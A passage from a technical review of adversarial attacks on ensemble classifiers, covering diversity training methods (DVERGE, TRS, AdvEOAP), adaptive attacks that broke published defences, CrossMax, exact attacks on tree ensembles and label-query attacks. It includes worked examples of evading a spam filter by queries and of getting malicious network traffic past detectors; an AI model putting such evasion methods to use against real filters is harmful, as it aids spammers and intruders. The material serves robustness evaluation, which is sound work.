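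GAL was proposed as a defence against transfer attacks only. The simulated attacker knew the training data and the design of the networks, but not the trained parameters, so it made manipulated images for a substitute ensemble of five networks and then used them against the target ensemble. At a budget of 0.03, the most effective of five attacks reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ensemble of five ResNet-20s to 8.6% and that of a GAL ensemble to 50.0%. GAL also lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 88.9% to 84.0%. At a budget of 0.09, the most effective attack reduced the GAL ensemble's accuracy to 11.7%.

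### Different weak features: DVERGE

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, started from the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that independently trained networks learn the same fragile features. Their method trains each member on images that contain the other members' weak features. One step works roughly like this:

1. Take a training image, such as a ship, and another at random, such as a cat.
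2. Alter the cat picture, within a budget, until one layer of member A responds to it almost as it does to the ship.
3. Train the other members to label the altered picture "cat".

One training method slightly alters an image of a cat so that one member of the ensemble, A, detects a ship, though a person still sees a cat. The altered image is the z that minimises ‖f(z) − f(x)‖² subject to d(z, xₛ) ≤ ε, where x is an image of a ship, xₛ is the original cat image, f is the output of a chosen layer of A and d is the l-infinity distance. The other members train on the altered image with the label "cat", so they learn not to rely on the features that misled A. Each member in turn supplies altered images for the others, and the method picks a new layer at random for each pass through the data.

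Yang and colleagues first considered training the other members to maximise their loss on the ship label. That loss has no upper limit, which could have made training unstable, so they switched to the cat label.

Adversarial training stops a network from using fragile features. DVERGE lets each network in an ensemble use them, as long as the other networks rely on different ones, so it loses less accuracy on ordinary images.

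Transfer between members fell sharply. In an ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the manipulated images that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP and over 80% for two of the three GAL members. The table gives accuracy for ensembles of eight ResNet-20s. The transfer attacks used substitute models trained in the ordinary way, and an image counted as correct only if the ensemble resisted all 30 manipulated versions. The white-box attack was PGD with 50 steps.

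| Training method | Unmodified images | Transfer, budget 0.03 | White-box, budget 0.01 | White-box, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

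DVERGE was the best of the diversity methods in every attack column, but at a budget of 0.03 it was far behind adversarial training against a white-box attacker. The three-member ensemble had a white-box accuracy of only 2.2% at that budget, even though transfer between its members was only 3% to 6%. A white-box attacker does not need transfer, because it can search directly for one image that fools the average of all the members. In the earlier linear example, members that used entirely different features were no harder to attack together than separately under an l-infinity budget. Yang and colleagues expected this weakness, because their method spreads the vulnerabilities among the members without removing them.

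The protection against transfer also depended on the attacker's substitute models. When the attacker trained these with DVERGE too, the eight-member ensemble's accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. With five members and a larger limit on changes to the training images, 79% of the images manipulated to fool one member still fooled one of the others, which Yang and colleagues could not explain.

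Some of DVERGE's robustness comes from stronger individual members. Yang and colleagues compared a version that always took features from an early layer with one that always used a late layer. Using a late layer reduced the transfer of attacks between members, but it also left each member less robust on its own. Against a white-box attack with a budget of 0.01, the three-member ensemble scored 39.3% with an early layer and 31.0% with a late one, so the version with lower transfer was the weaker ensemble.

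Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised accuracy on unmodified images from 79.4% to 85.0% but lowered accuracy against white-box attacks of size 0.03 from 48.9% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the networks' limited capacity, since learning diverse fragile features leaves less of it for robust ones.

### Smooth members: TRS

*TRS* (2021) explains why different gradients are not enough. Two decision boundaries can zigzag along the same line, one shifted by half a tooth, so that their edges are at right angles almost everywhere. If the teeth are small, the boundaries are still close together, and a change that crosses one will usually cross the other soon after. The gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the area the attacker can reach, unless the gradient changes slowly.

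The paper proves an upper limit on transfer that takes this into account. It covers attacks with an l2 budget of ε that try to make two models give the same chosen wrong label. The probability of success is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary data, ℓ is the smallest loss either model has for the attacker's label on an unaltered input, B is the largest gradient length and S is the largest cosine between the two gradients. β measures how quickly the gradients can change, and is 0 for a linear model.

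In the formula, suppose ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 4, ε = 1 and B = 1. With β = 0, the limit is 10% for parallel gradients and 8.7% for perpendicular ones. Halving B lowers it to 6.7% even if the gradients stay parallel. With B = 1 and perpendicular gradients, raising β to 1 increases the limit to 15.5%. These are limits, not actual transfer rates, but in this example the gradients' length and rate of change matter more than the angle between them. Short gradients also make each member harder to attack alone.

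The training method, Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS), therefore adds two penalties for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max (‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖)

The first penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. GAL is lowest when they point in opposite directions, so a change that raises one member's loss lowers the other's, which the paper argues makes the members contradict each other. For the second penalty, training searches the area around each image for the point where the gradients are longest and shortens them there.

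In tests with three ResNet-20s against 50-step PGD at a budget of 0.01, TRS was 50.5% accurate, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE. At 0.02, the figures were 15.1% and 10.5%. A version with only the angle penalty scored 0% at both budgets. Shortening the gradients only at the training images, without searching around them, gave 15.7% at 0.01 and 0.5% at 0.02. According to the paper, both penalties are important, though the smoothness penalty contributes slightly more.

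TRS was less accurate than DVERGE on unmodified images (86.7% against 91.9%) and less robust to an attack with a single large step. The search makes training slow, at about 1,290 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, compared with 350 for DVERGE and 33 for ADP.

Later work has also combined smoothness with diversity. *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) does so using low curvature, another name for smoothness. *LOTOS* (2024) limits how much each layer can stretch its input and also makes corresponding layers in different members respond to different directions. Adding the second constraint noticeably reduced transfer between members but made each member slightly less accurate and less robust. To test whether the trade was worthwhile, the paper attacked ensembles of three with images made to fool separately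 trained substitutes. This is a much easier test to pass than a white-box attack, as the DVERGE results showed.

### Different mistakes under attack: AdvEOAP

ADP makes members disagree about the wrong labels of ordinary images. Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to attacked images, in a method called AdvEOAP. They give every member ordinary adversarial training, with PGD images made for that member. They then add a diversity term, much like ADP's, for the probabilities that the members give to the wrong labels on these manipulated images. In symbols, the loss is

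sum of the members' worst-case losses − λ · [H(average of the wrong-label probabilities) + α · log(squared volume)]

with λ = 10 and α = 0.02. The term suits the theory described earlier, because diverse predictions on attacked images raise both gradient and cross diversity.

Suppose an ensemble averages the probabilities from three networks on a task with four labels, and an attack makes each network give the correct label 0.4 and one wrong label 0.6. If all three networks favour the same wrong label, the ensemble gives that label 0.6 and is wrong. If each favours a different wrong label, the ensemble gives the correct label 0.4 and each wrong label 0.2, so it is right even though every network is wrong.

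This example differs from a real attack because, during training, each member predicts from a different manipulated image, made for that member. An attacker submits a single image and can choose one that pushes several members towards the same wrong label. The diversity term does not directly prevent this, so the defence depends heavily on how well each member resists manipulated images on its own.

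### The 2025 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared AdvEOAP with seven other ensemble methods. These included two that have not come up yet:

- PDD (2021) makes the members' internal features differ by using dropout during training.
- iGAT, by Deng and Mu, takes manipulated images that are hard for the whole ensemble and uses a probabilistic rule to decide which members train on each one. It also adds a penalty for the members' most severe weaknesses. Deng and Mu reported that it improved existing ensembles by up to 17% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under both white-box and black-box attacks.

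Each ensemble had eight ResNet-20s, and the attacks had an l-infinity budget of 0.03. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over 50 runs. The one-step attack makes a single large change to the input along the gradient.

| Method | One-step attack | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvEOAP | 55.7% | 52.9% | 47.9% |
| ADP with adversarial training | 55.5% | 46.6% | 42.2% |
| TRS | 39.4% | 37.3% | 32.6% |
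| iGAT, based on ADP | 20.0% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| DVERGE | 28.5% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| PDD | 23.8% | 17.4% | 1.0% |
| GAL | 12.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AdvEOAP did about as well under MORA, an attack designed for ensembles, scoring 48.3%. PDD's drop from 17.4% to 1.0% suggests gradient masking, since AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients. ADP and GAL had no robustness left after 40 steps of PGD.

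Guo and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves, and some of their results differ from what the methods' designers reported. Their DVERGE ensemble scored 4.7% under 40-step PGD, while Yang and colleagues measured 10.7% under 50 steps with the same number of members and the same budget. TRS did much better than in its own paper, which reported 15.1% at the smaller budget of 0.02, though for an ensemble of three members instead of eight. The strangest result is for iGAT, because the version they tested builds on ADP with adversarial training and should improve on it, yet scored 30 points lower. Either iGAT's gains depend heavily on the training settings, or something went wrong in the rerun.

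AdvEOAP's designers ran the experiments, so the size of its lead over the other adversarially trained ensembles is hard to judge. The collapse of ADP, GAL and DVERGE without adversarial training is much more certain, because the DVERGE and TRS papers found the same pattern in their own tests.

### How much the diversity term adds

Guo and colleagues also trained AdvEOAP without its diversity term, which leaves an ordinary ensemble of adversarially trained networks. Under Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, this ensemble had an accuracy of 50.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.0% with the diversity term. The gain of 1.2 points was consistent between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and it was similar on handwritten digits, at 1.4 points. The term adds less than two seconds to each two-minute pass through CIFAR-10.

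Adversarial training therefore accounts for nearly all of AdvEOAP's robustness. Without the diversity term, AdvEOAP is an average of eight adversarially trained networks, and this version also beat all seven rival methods under the same attack, including ADP with adversarial training (44.2%) and TRS (36.7%).

The earlier papers contain similar evidence. Adding TRS to an adversarially trained ensemble raised accuracy under PGD from 88.4% to 90.7% at a budget of 0.01, but only from 76.1% to 76.6% at 0.02. These figures are high because the paper uses a conditional measure, which appears to leave out images that the ensemble mislabels without any attack. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training lowered white-box accuracy at 0.03. Pang and colleagues measured a 3.4-point gain from adding ADP, but under an attack of only ten steps.

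### Several small networks or one large one

Adding more members to an ensemble helps little once each one is adversarially trained. In Yang and colleagues' tests, going from three adversarially trained ResNet-20s to eight raised accuracy against white-box attacks with a perturbation size of 0.03 only from 48.2% to 48.9%.

The best single networks are far more robust than any of these ensembles. The leader on RobustBench, by Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.7% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 47.9% for AdvEOAP at 0.03. But that network has about 366 million parameters, around 170 times as many as eight ResNet-20s combined (about 2.2 million), and it was trained on far more images. The gap of about 26 points therefore mostly reflects size and data, and we can't tell from it whether one network is better than eight.

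Mądry and colleagues' single CIFAR-10 network from 2017 has about 46 million parameters and scores 44.0% on RobustBench. AdvEOAP's eight small networks score slightly higher with about a twentieth of the parameters, but they were tested at a slightly smaller perturbation budget and benefited from several more years of research on training.

A fair test would compare a single network with an ensemble that has the same total number of parameters and is trained on the same images. There is some reason to expect the single network to do better, at least at this scale. Adversarial training needs much larger networks than ordinary training does, as Yang and colleagues point out, and each of the eight ResNet-20s is too small.

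## Attacks aimed at the whole ensemble

An ensemble is a single function of its input, however many models it contains. If member i computes fᵢ(x) and the combination rule is C, an attacker faces

F(x) = C(f₁(x), f₂(x), …, f_M(x))

and needs only one input within the budget for which F gives the wrong label. The gradient of F is a weighted sum of the members' gradients, in which the weight of member i is the rate at which C changes with fᵢ.

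Low transfer between the members is therefore weak evidence that F is robust, as the white-box attacks on DVERGE showed.

### Combining weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences make a strong one. Their attacks were adaptive, meaning that they designed each one for the defence it faced, with full knowledge of how that defence worked. An optimiser searched for the altered image x′ that minimises

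‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′)

where J is a penalty that stays high until the defence gives a wrong answer, and c sets how much the penalty counts. They drew 100 test images from each data set, kept those that the network labelled correctly, and measured the average l2 size of the successful changes.

The first defence, feature squeezing, classifies three versions of each image: the original, one with fewer brightness levels, and one smoothed with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. Reducing the brightness levels should erase small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should erase large changes to a few. The system rejects the image if the class probabilities for the three versions differ by more than a threshold. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who did not know about the defence.

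| What the attacker had to fool | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| The network with fewer brightness levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| The network with smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| The detector that combines both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The attacks behind these figures succeeded on every image. Rounding the brightness levels leaves no usable gradient, because a tiny change usually leaves the rounded image the same. He and colleagues therefore followed only the gradients of the original and smoothed versions, and checked at each step whether the rounded version also fooled the model.

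On the digits, the combined detector made the attacker's task harder. A change of 4.76 equals a shift of about 0.17 in every pixel, which a person can easily see, although He and colleagues call it very small. On CIFAR-10 the average shift was only about three of the 255 brightness steps. The altered pictures also had a lower average disagreement score than ordinary ones, 0.168 against 0.225, so a stricter threshold would have rejected many ordinary pictures as well. The combination seems easier to fool than brightness reduction alone, which is odd because it includes brightness reduction. The attack on brightness reduction alone had probably not found the smallest possible change.

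The second defence combines one general classifier for all ten digits with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. For every digit, one specialist covers the digits that attacks most often confuse it with, and another covers the rest. The system accepts a label when the general classifier and every specialist trained on that digit agree on it. He and colleagues minimised the sum of those classifiers' penalties. For every image, this made them all agree on a wrong label, with an average change of 2.50. That is 81% more than the 1.38 required for the network alone, but He and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance, which is harder than causing any mistake. The 1.38 appears to come from the easier kind of attack, so the defence probably added less than 81%.

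The third test combined three detectors whose designers had not planned to use them together. One was a separate classifier trained to recognise manipulated images, one did the same from the network's inner layers, and one checked whether the final layer's output was typical of the training data. The system rejected an image if any of the three objected. He and colleagues turned the classifier and its detectors into one network with an eleventh class, "manipulated", whose score was

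(D + 1) × the highest of the ten ordinary scores

where D is the largest detector output and is positive when any detector objects. The eleventh class then wins exactly when the system would reject the image, so an ordinary attack that aims for any other wrong class also avoids the detectors. The change needed rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

Images made to fool only one of these detectors often fooled the others. Those made for the inner-layer detector fooled the separate classifier 51% of the time and the third detector 92% of the time. Although images made for the third detector fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, the joint attack still succeeded.

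Using many more defences is a natural response. *ATHENA* (2020) argues that no set of two or three image transformations works against every kind of attack, but that many varied ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. Its design trains each model in the ensemble on images altered in a different way and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) describes adaptive attacks on transformation-based ensembles and concludes that these ensembles are less robust than expected.

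### Exact attacks on decision trees

A sum of decision trees can still be easy to evade even though its output changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Suppose three trees each test a different pixel and output +1 if its value is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise. An image with values 0.51, 0.52 and 0.9 scores 3, the highest possible score. Lowering the first two pixels to just below 0.5 changes the score to −1, although neither pixel moves much more than 0.02.

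Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found a way to compute the smallest change that fools such an ensemble exactly. They write the search as a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist:

1. Give each threshold test, such as "is x₅ below 0.3?", a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Require the answers to be consistent, so that a value below 0.3 is also below 0.6.
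2. Give each leaf, or end point, of each tree a variable. Require exactly one leaf per tree to be active, and require it to match the answers on the path that leads to it.
3. Require the values of the active leaves to add up to a score on the wrong side of zero.
4. Minimise the distance from the original input.

The trees' output depends only on which interval between thresholds each feature falls in. The smallest change that puts a feature in a given interval moves it to that interval's nearest edge, so the distance becomes a weighted sum of the yes/no variables, or the largest of several such sums for the l-infinity distance.

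Kantchelian and colleagues use 3-SAT, the logic puzzle that Guo and colleagues also used, to prove that the problem is NP-complete in the worst case. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −n if it is false, where n is the number of clauses. One false clause makes the total negative, so an input with a positive score exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Ensembles trained on real data were much easier for the solver.

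In one study, researchers trained seven kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 11,876 images, and attacked 100 test images that all the models classified correctly. The models included an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees, a random forest of 80 trees, a small neural network, an SVM with a curved boundary and two linear models. The boosted trees and random forest were among the most accurate, with error rates of 0.25% and 0.20%, but they could be fooled with the smallest changes to the images, whichever of the four distance measures was used. The linear models had error rates of 1.5% but were harder to fool.

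Kantchelian and colleagues then made the boosted trees more robust with a form of adversarial training. Before adding each new tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image to fool the current ensemble, and added the altered images with their correct labels. Fooling the new ensemble required changing more pixels than for any other model, and its error rate fell slightly to 0.20%. However, it was easier to fool than the original trees under l1, l2 and l-infinity, which the training had not covered. The pixel count may also overstate its robustness, because the solver could not finish on this ensemble within a day and they used the best attack it had found after an hour.

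### Three neural ensembles tested again

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, three of them ensembles, and broke them all. Most of the designers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded by using existing techniques more carefully, and almost all the designers they contacted accepted the results.

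The first was ADP, which trains members to favour different wrong labels. Pang and colleagues had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' code and trained networks, and gradually strengthened the attack.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test, with 10 steps of PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
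| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image, from different random starts | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that were left | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

The original attack could not have explored the whole budget, because PGD starts from a random point and each of the attack's ten steps was a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at the lower limit can therefore get no further than its original value. This would also explain a published result that Tramèr and colleagues found suspicious, in which a nearly identical attack that starts from the unaltered image did better than PGD. ADP also seemed to beat adversarial training, by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02, which was another warning sign.

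The attack that finally broke the ensemble starts from a heavily altered image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. Pang and colleagues had tried many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD, so if one stopped too early or got stuck, the others probably would too.

The second ensemble is based on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so the receiver can correct errors. Each class has a code word of zeros and ones, and each member predicts one digit of it. The ensemble chooses the class whose code word is closest to the members' outputs. With six members, the code words could be 000000 for cat, 111000 for dog and 000111 for ship. If one member is wrong about a picture of a cat, the ensemble still classifies it correctly, since an output such as 100000 is closest to 000000. If two are wrong, the output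 may be 110000, which is closer to dog.

Its designers had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure revealed a problem. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture uniform grey, so no classifier can do much better than guess.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to rounding errors that ruined the gradient. The code mapped each member's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the result to probabilities and took another logarithm for the attack. They removed the unnecessary conversions and attacked the raw scores, which cut accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts each, and kept any intermediate image that fooled the ensemble, which cut accuracy to below 5%.

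The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks. One uses ordinary numerical precision, and the other two store their weights and internal signals in only two or four bits. The designers had measured 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the plain average of the members' probabilities and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third as large.

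The average is an imperfect target when three members vote, because an attack needs to fool only two of them and may waste part of its budget on the third. Tramèr and colleagues recommend consistent objectives, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack, but they knowingly did not follow that advice here. They tried the simplest attack first, and it worked well enough that they had little reason to build a better one.

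### Why ordinary attacks stall on ensembles

Weak attacks or gradient masking had made all three ensembles look much stronger than they were. Masking can happen in a single network, but combining networks creates more opportunities for it.

When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, the members that are already unsure mostly determine the direction of a gradient-based attack. For a network with two labels, the probability p changes with the raw score at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. A very confident member therefore adds almost nothing to the ensemble's gradient.

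When members are trained to have different gradients, those gradients can also cancel out. If raising a pixel's value increases one member's error by 3 units and lowers another's by 3, the average gradient for that pixel is zero. The average then doesn't show an attacker which way to change the pixel, although changing it might be the easiest way to fool the first member.

*MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) is an attack designed to address these two problems. At each step, it measures how strongly each member's output affects the differences between the ensemble's scores, uses this to estimate how easy that member is to attack, and reweights the members' gradients accordingly. The rest of the attack resembles PGD, with refinements from other strong methods, such as momentum, a step-size schedule and several target labels.

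An attacker often does not need to fool most of the members. If an ensemble averages probabilities and its three members give the correct one of two labels 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, two of them are right, but the average is 0.38 and the ensemble is wrong. Yu and colleagues found many such cases in ensembles of eight that average raw scores, where one badly wrong member can have even more influence. Attacks designed to fool every member solve a harder problem than necessary here.

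MORA was tested on ensembles that averaged probabilities, averaged raw scores or voted. A vote has no gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation. It divides each member's scores by 0.1 before converting them to probabilities, which puts nearly all the weight on the top label but preserves a gradient. MORA reduced the accuracy of most of the ensemble defences to 0% or close to it, within a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures with 100 classes. It often needed far less computation than competing attacks, and it showed that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several of the defences.

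Adversarially trained models do not collapse in this way, as AdvEOAP's results under MORA showed. Xie and colleagues ran a combination of 17 attacks on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models, nearly all of which rely on adversarial training, and measured accuracy less than one percentage point lower than under AutoAttack.

### Ensembles over altered copies of the input

A single network can also act as an ensemble by classifying several altered copies of the same image and averaging the results. Mixup inference, another of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, blends the image with randomly chosen other pictures, with 60% of the weight on the original, and averages the network's scores over 15 blends. Its designers reported that an adversarially trained network using it reached about 57% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42.5% for the network on its own.

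The designers had run several attacks against random blends and averaged the resulting changes to the input, but averaging failed attacks rarely gives a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack and averaged the gradient over new random blends at every step, which gave PGD a stable direction to follow. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, and the defence had added almost no robustness.

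In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a more elaborate design and reported much stronger results. It makes four copies of each picture, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges them all to the original size. It adds random noise and small random changes in position, contrast and colour, then feeds the copies to one network as a stack of 12 colour channels. The idea comes from the way people see an object, through constant small eye movements and at varying sharpness.

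The second part of the design uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the features in many of these layers still resemble those of a dog. They therefore trained a classifier on each of these layers and combined the classifiers into an ensemble.

The third part is the rule that combines them, called CrossMax. An ordinary average of raw scores lets one member with an extreme score outvote the rest. CrossMax limits this in three steps:

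1. Subtract each member's highest score from all of that member's scores.
2. Subtract from each class the highest score that any member now gives it.
3. Take the median for each class, or the k-th highest score when the members are layers of one network.

For example, two members score dog and cat at (4, 1) and (3, 1), and an attacker has pushed the third to (0, 20). The averages are 2.3 for dog and 7.3 for cat, so averaging wrongly chooses the cat. After the first step the scores are (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). The second step changes nothing, since the highest score in each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for dog and −2 for cat, so CrossMax chooses the dog.

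Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 result matched the best three models on RobustBench, and the CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best. Light adversarial training raised the results to 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the model produced changes that a person could recognise as parts of the target class, which they took as a sign of genuine robustness.

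Parts of the design make gradients unreliable, though. Its random noise changes the answer from one query to the next. The median for a class depends on only one member at a time (or two, if the number of members is even), and which member that is changes as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker and count it as an advantage. But it can also make a gradient attack fail even though manipulated inputs that fool the ensemble still exist.

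*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, reported that the defence failed. Fort (2025) describes a serious error in the paper's first version in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The changes grew to about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. Zhang confirmed the mistake in December 2024, and Tramèr apologised for it publicly two days later.

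The corrected version, from February 2025, stays within the budget and reaches a similar conclusion with less extreme numbers. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The four researchers attribute the original results to gradient masking. They describe the earlier bug, which Fort found, and now check the size of every change with a separate script.

Fort had argued in January 2025 that they had tested a simple demonstration version. In a preliminary test of a stronger version, using all 54 layers of its network, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attacks within the budget. This does not conflict with the corrected result, because the models differ and a better attack could lower either figure. Even if it holds, 20% is less than half of both the 48% in the original paper and the best adversarially trained model's score at the time.

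Fort also suggested that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, an audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly gave the same answers as the model, labelling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. Two pictures are very little evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their labels, which supports the general point. That share is far too small to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

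### Ensembles on security data

Most of these tests used images. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) tested ensembles on data about network attacks, malware and Twitter spam, with 12 detectors and 15 attacks. The table shows how often an attack got malicious network traffic past several of the detectors. PGD had an l-infinity budget of 0.05, and the two label-query attacks had an l1 budget of 1.

| Detector | PGD | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
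|---|---|---|---|
| Single neural network | 99.5% | 65.1% | 76.6% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 98.5% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| Random forest | not possible | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Ensemble of tree models | not possible | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Ensemble of both kinds | not possible | 96.6% | 96.6% |

Label-query attacks beat the tree models and the mixed ensemble almost every time, a weakness that testing only with gradient attacks would miss. The neural ensemble was slightly harder to fool than the single network, but PGD defeated both. A close relative of PGD that starts from the unaltered input, with the same budget, succeeded against the neural ensemble only 57.9% of the time. A gap of 40 points between two such similar attacks suggests that at least one of them had poor settings, so the lower success rates in the study probably overstate the detectors' robustness.

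Zhang and colleagues also built an attack that mixes several methods and searches for the best weight for each. It beat the ensembles more than half the time on every data set they tried. Adversarial training against several attacks at once could fail just as badly. On the network data, two standard versions stopped at least 98% of the inputs from five attacks but only 4.9% and 3.9% of those from a sixth. The sixth attack concentrates its changes on a few features, and an attacker who can choose between methods will use it.

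Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to tune how much each attack counts during training. It stopped 98.2% of the mixed attacks on the same data and 82% to 91% on three other data sets. They tested it mainly on the kinds of attack used in training, so a new kind could succeed more often. Most of the attacks also altered lists of features instead of real files or traffic, and the researchers acknowledge that their attack budgets do not account for how much harder some features are to change than others.

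### How to test an ensemble defence

Tramèr and colleagues stress that no fixed program can replace an attack designed for the defence in question. Their case studies, together with the later ones, do suggest an order of work:

1. Write down the whole defence as one function, including any preprocessing, the combination rule and any option to reject the input. State the budget, and count an attack as successful only if the complete system accepts the input with a wrong label.
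2. Start with PGD on a simple target, such as the average of the members' raw scores. For steps without a gradient, such as rounding or voting, run the real step forwards and use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many random draws at every step.
3. Increase the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starts until accuracy stops falling. Aim at each wrong label separately, and keep any intermediate input that works.
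4. Look for signs of gradient masking. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, or below it, when the budget is large enough to erase the input. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attack with full knowledge should do at least as well as one that sees only labels. Random noise should not succeed where PGD fails.
5. Add attacks that work differently: one that reweights the members, one that starts from an input the ensemble already gets wrong, and one that uses no gradients. For tree ensembles, use an exact solver where it is fast enough.
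6. Check every successful input with separate code that measures its distance from the original and runs the finished defence on it again.
7. Repeat the test over a range of budgets and, where it matters, with other distances. Scionis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a test at one fixed budget can confuse a failed attack with a robust model, and the boosted trees above became weaker under three distances while improving under the fourth.
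8. Run equally strong attacks on the best single member and on one adversarially trained network of the same total size. If the defence also uses adversarial training, remove the other parts and test again, because Tramèr and colleagues found that several such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

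## Attacks that find the decision boundary by queries, and random choice of model

Most of the attacks on ensembles described so far follow gradients. Label-query attacks need only the final label and work on any ensemble that always gives the same answer to the same input. Some designers therefore randomise the answer by picking a different member or subset of features for each query.

### Searching with labels alone

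A label-query attack starts from an input that already has the label the attacker wants, and moves it towards the input the attacker wants misclassified. For example, the spam filter from the first section gives an email with x₁ bad words and x₂ good words a score of 2x₁ − x₂ − 3, and blocks it if the score is zero or more. A spammer wants to send an email with four bad words and one good word, but can see only whether each test message arrives.

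An ordinary message with no bad words and five good ones arrives. The message halfway between it and the spammer's original, with two bad words and three good ones, also arrives. The filter blocks the message halfway between that one and the original, with three bad words and two good ones, so the boundary lies between these last two. The spammer then tries nearby messages. One with two bad words and two good ones arrives, but one with two bad words and one good one does not. After five test messages, the spammer has an email three word changes from the original, the fewest that would get past this filter.

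*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this kind of search work on photographs. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which has four steps:

1. Start from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise.
2. Take a small random step that stays about as far from the original image, then a small step towards it.
3. Query the model. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and discard it otherwise.
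4. Adjust the step sizes according to how often the label stays wrong, and repeat from step 2.

The final changes were about as small as those that gradient-based attacks find, but the search is slow. Finding a good manipulated image can take hundreds of thousands of steps, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

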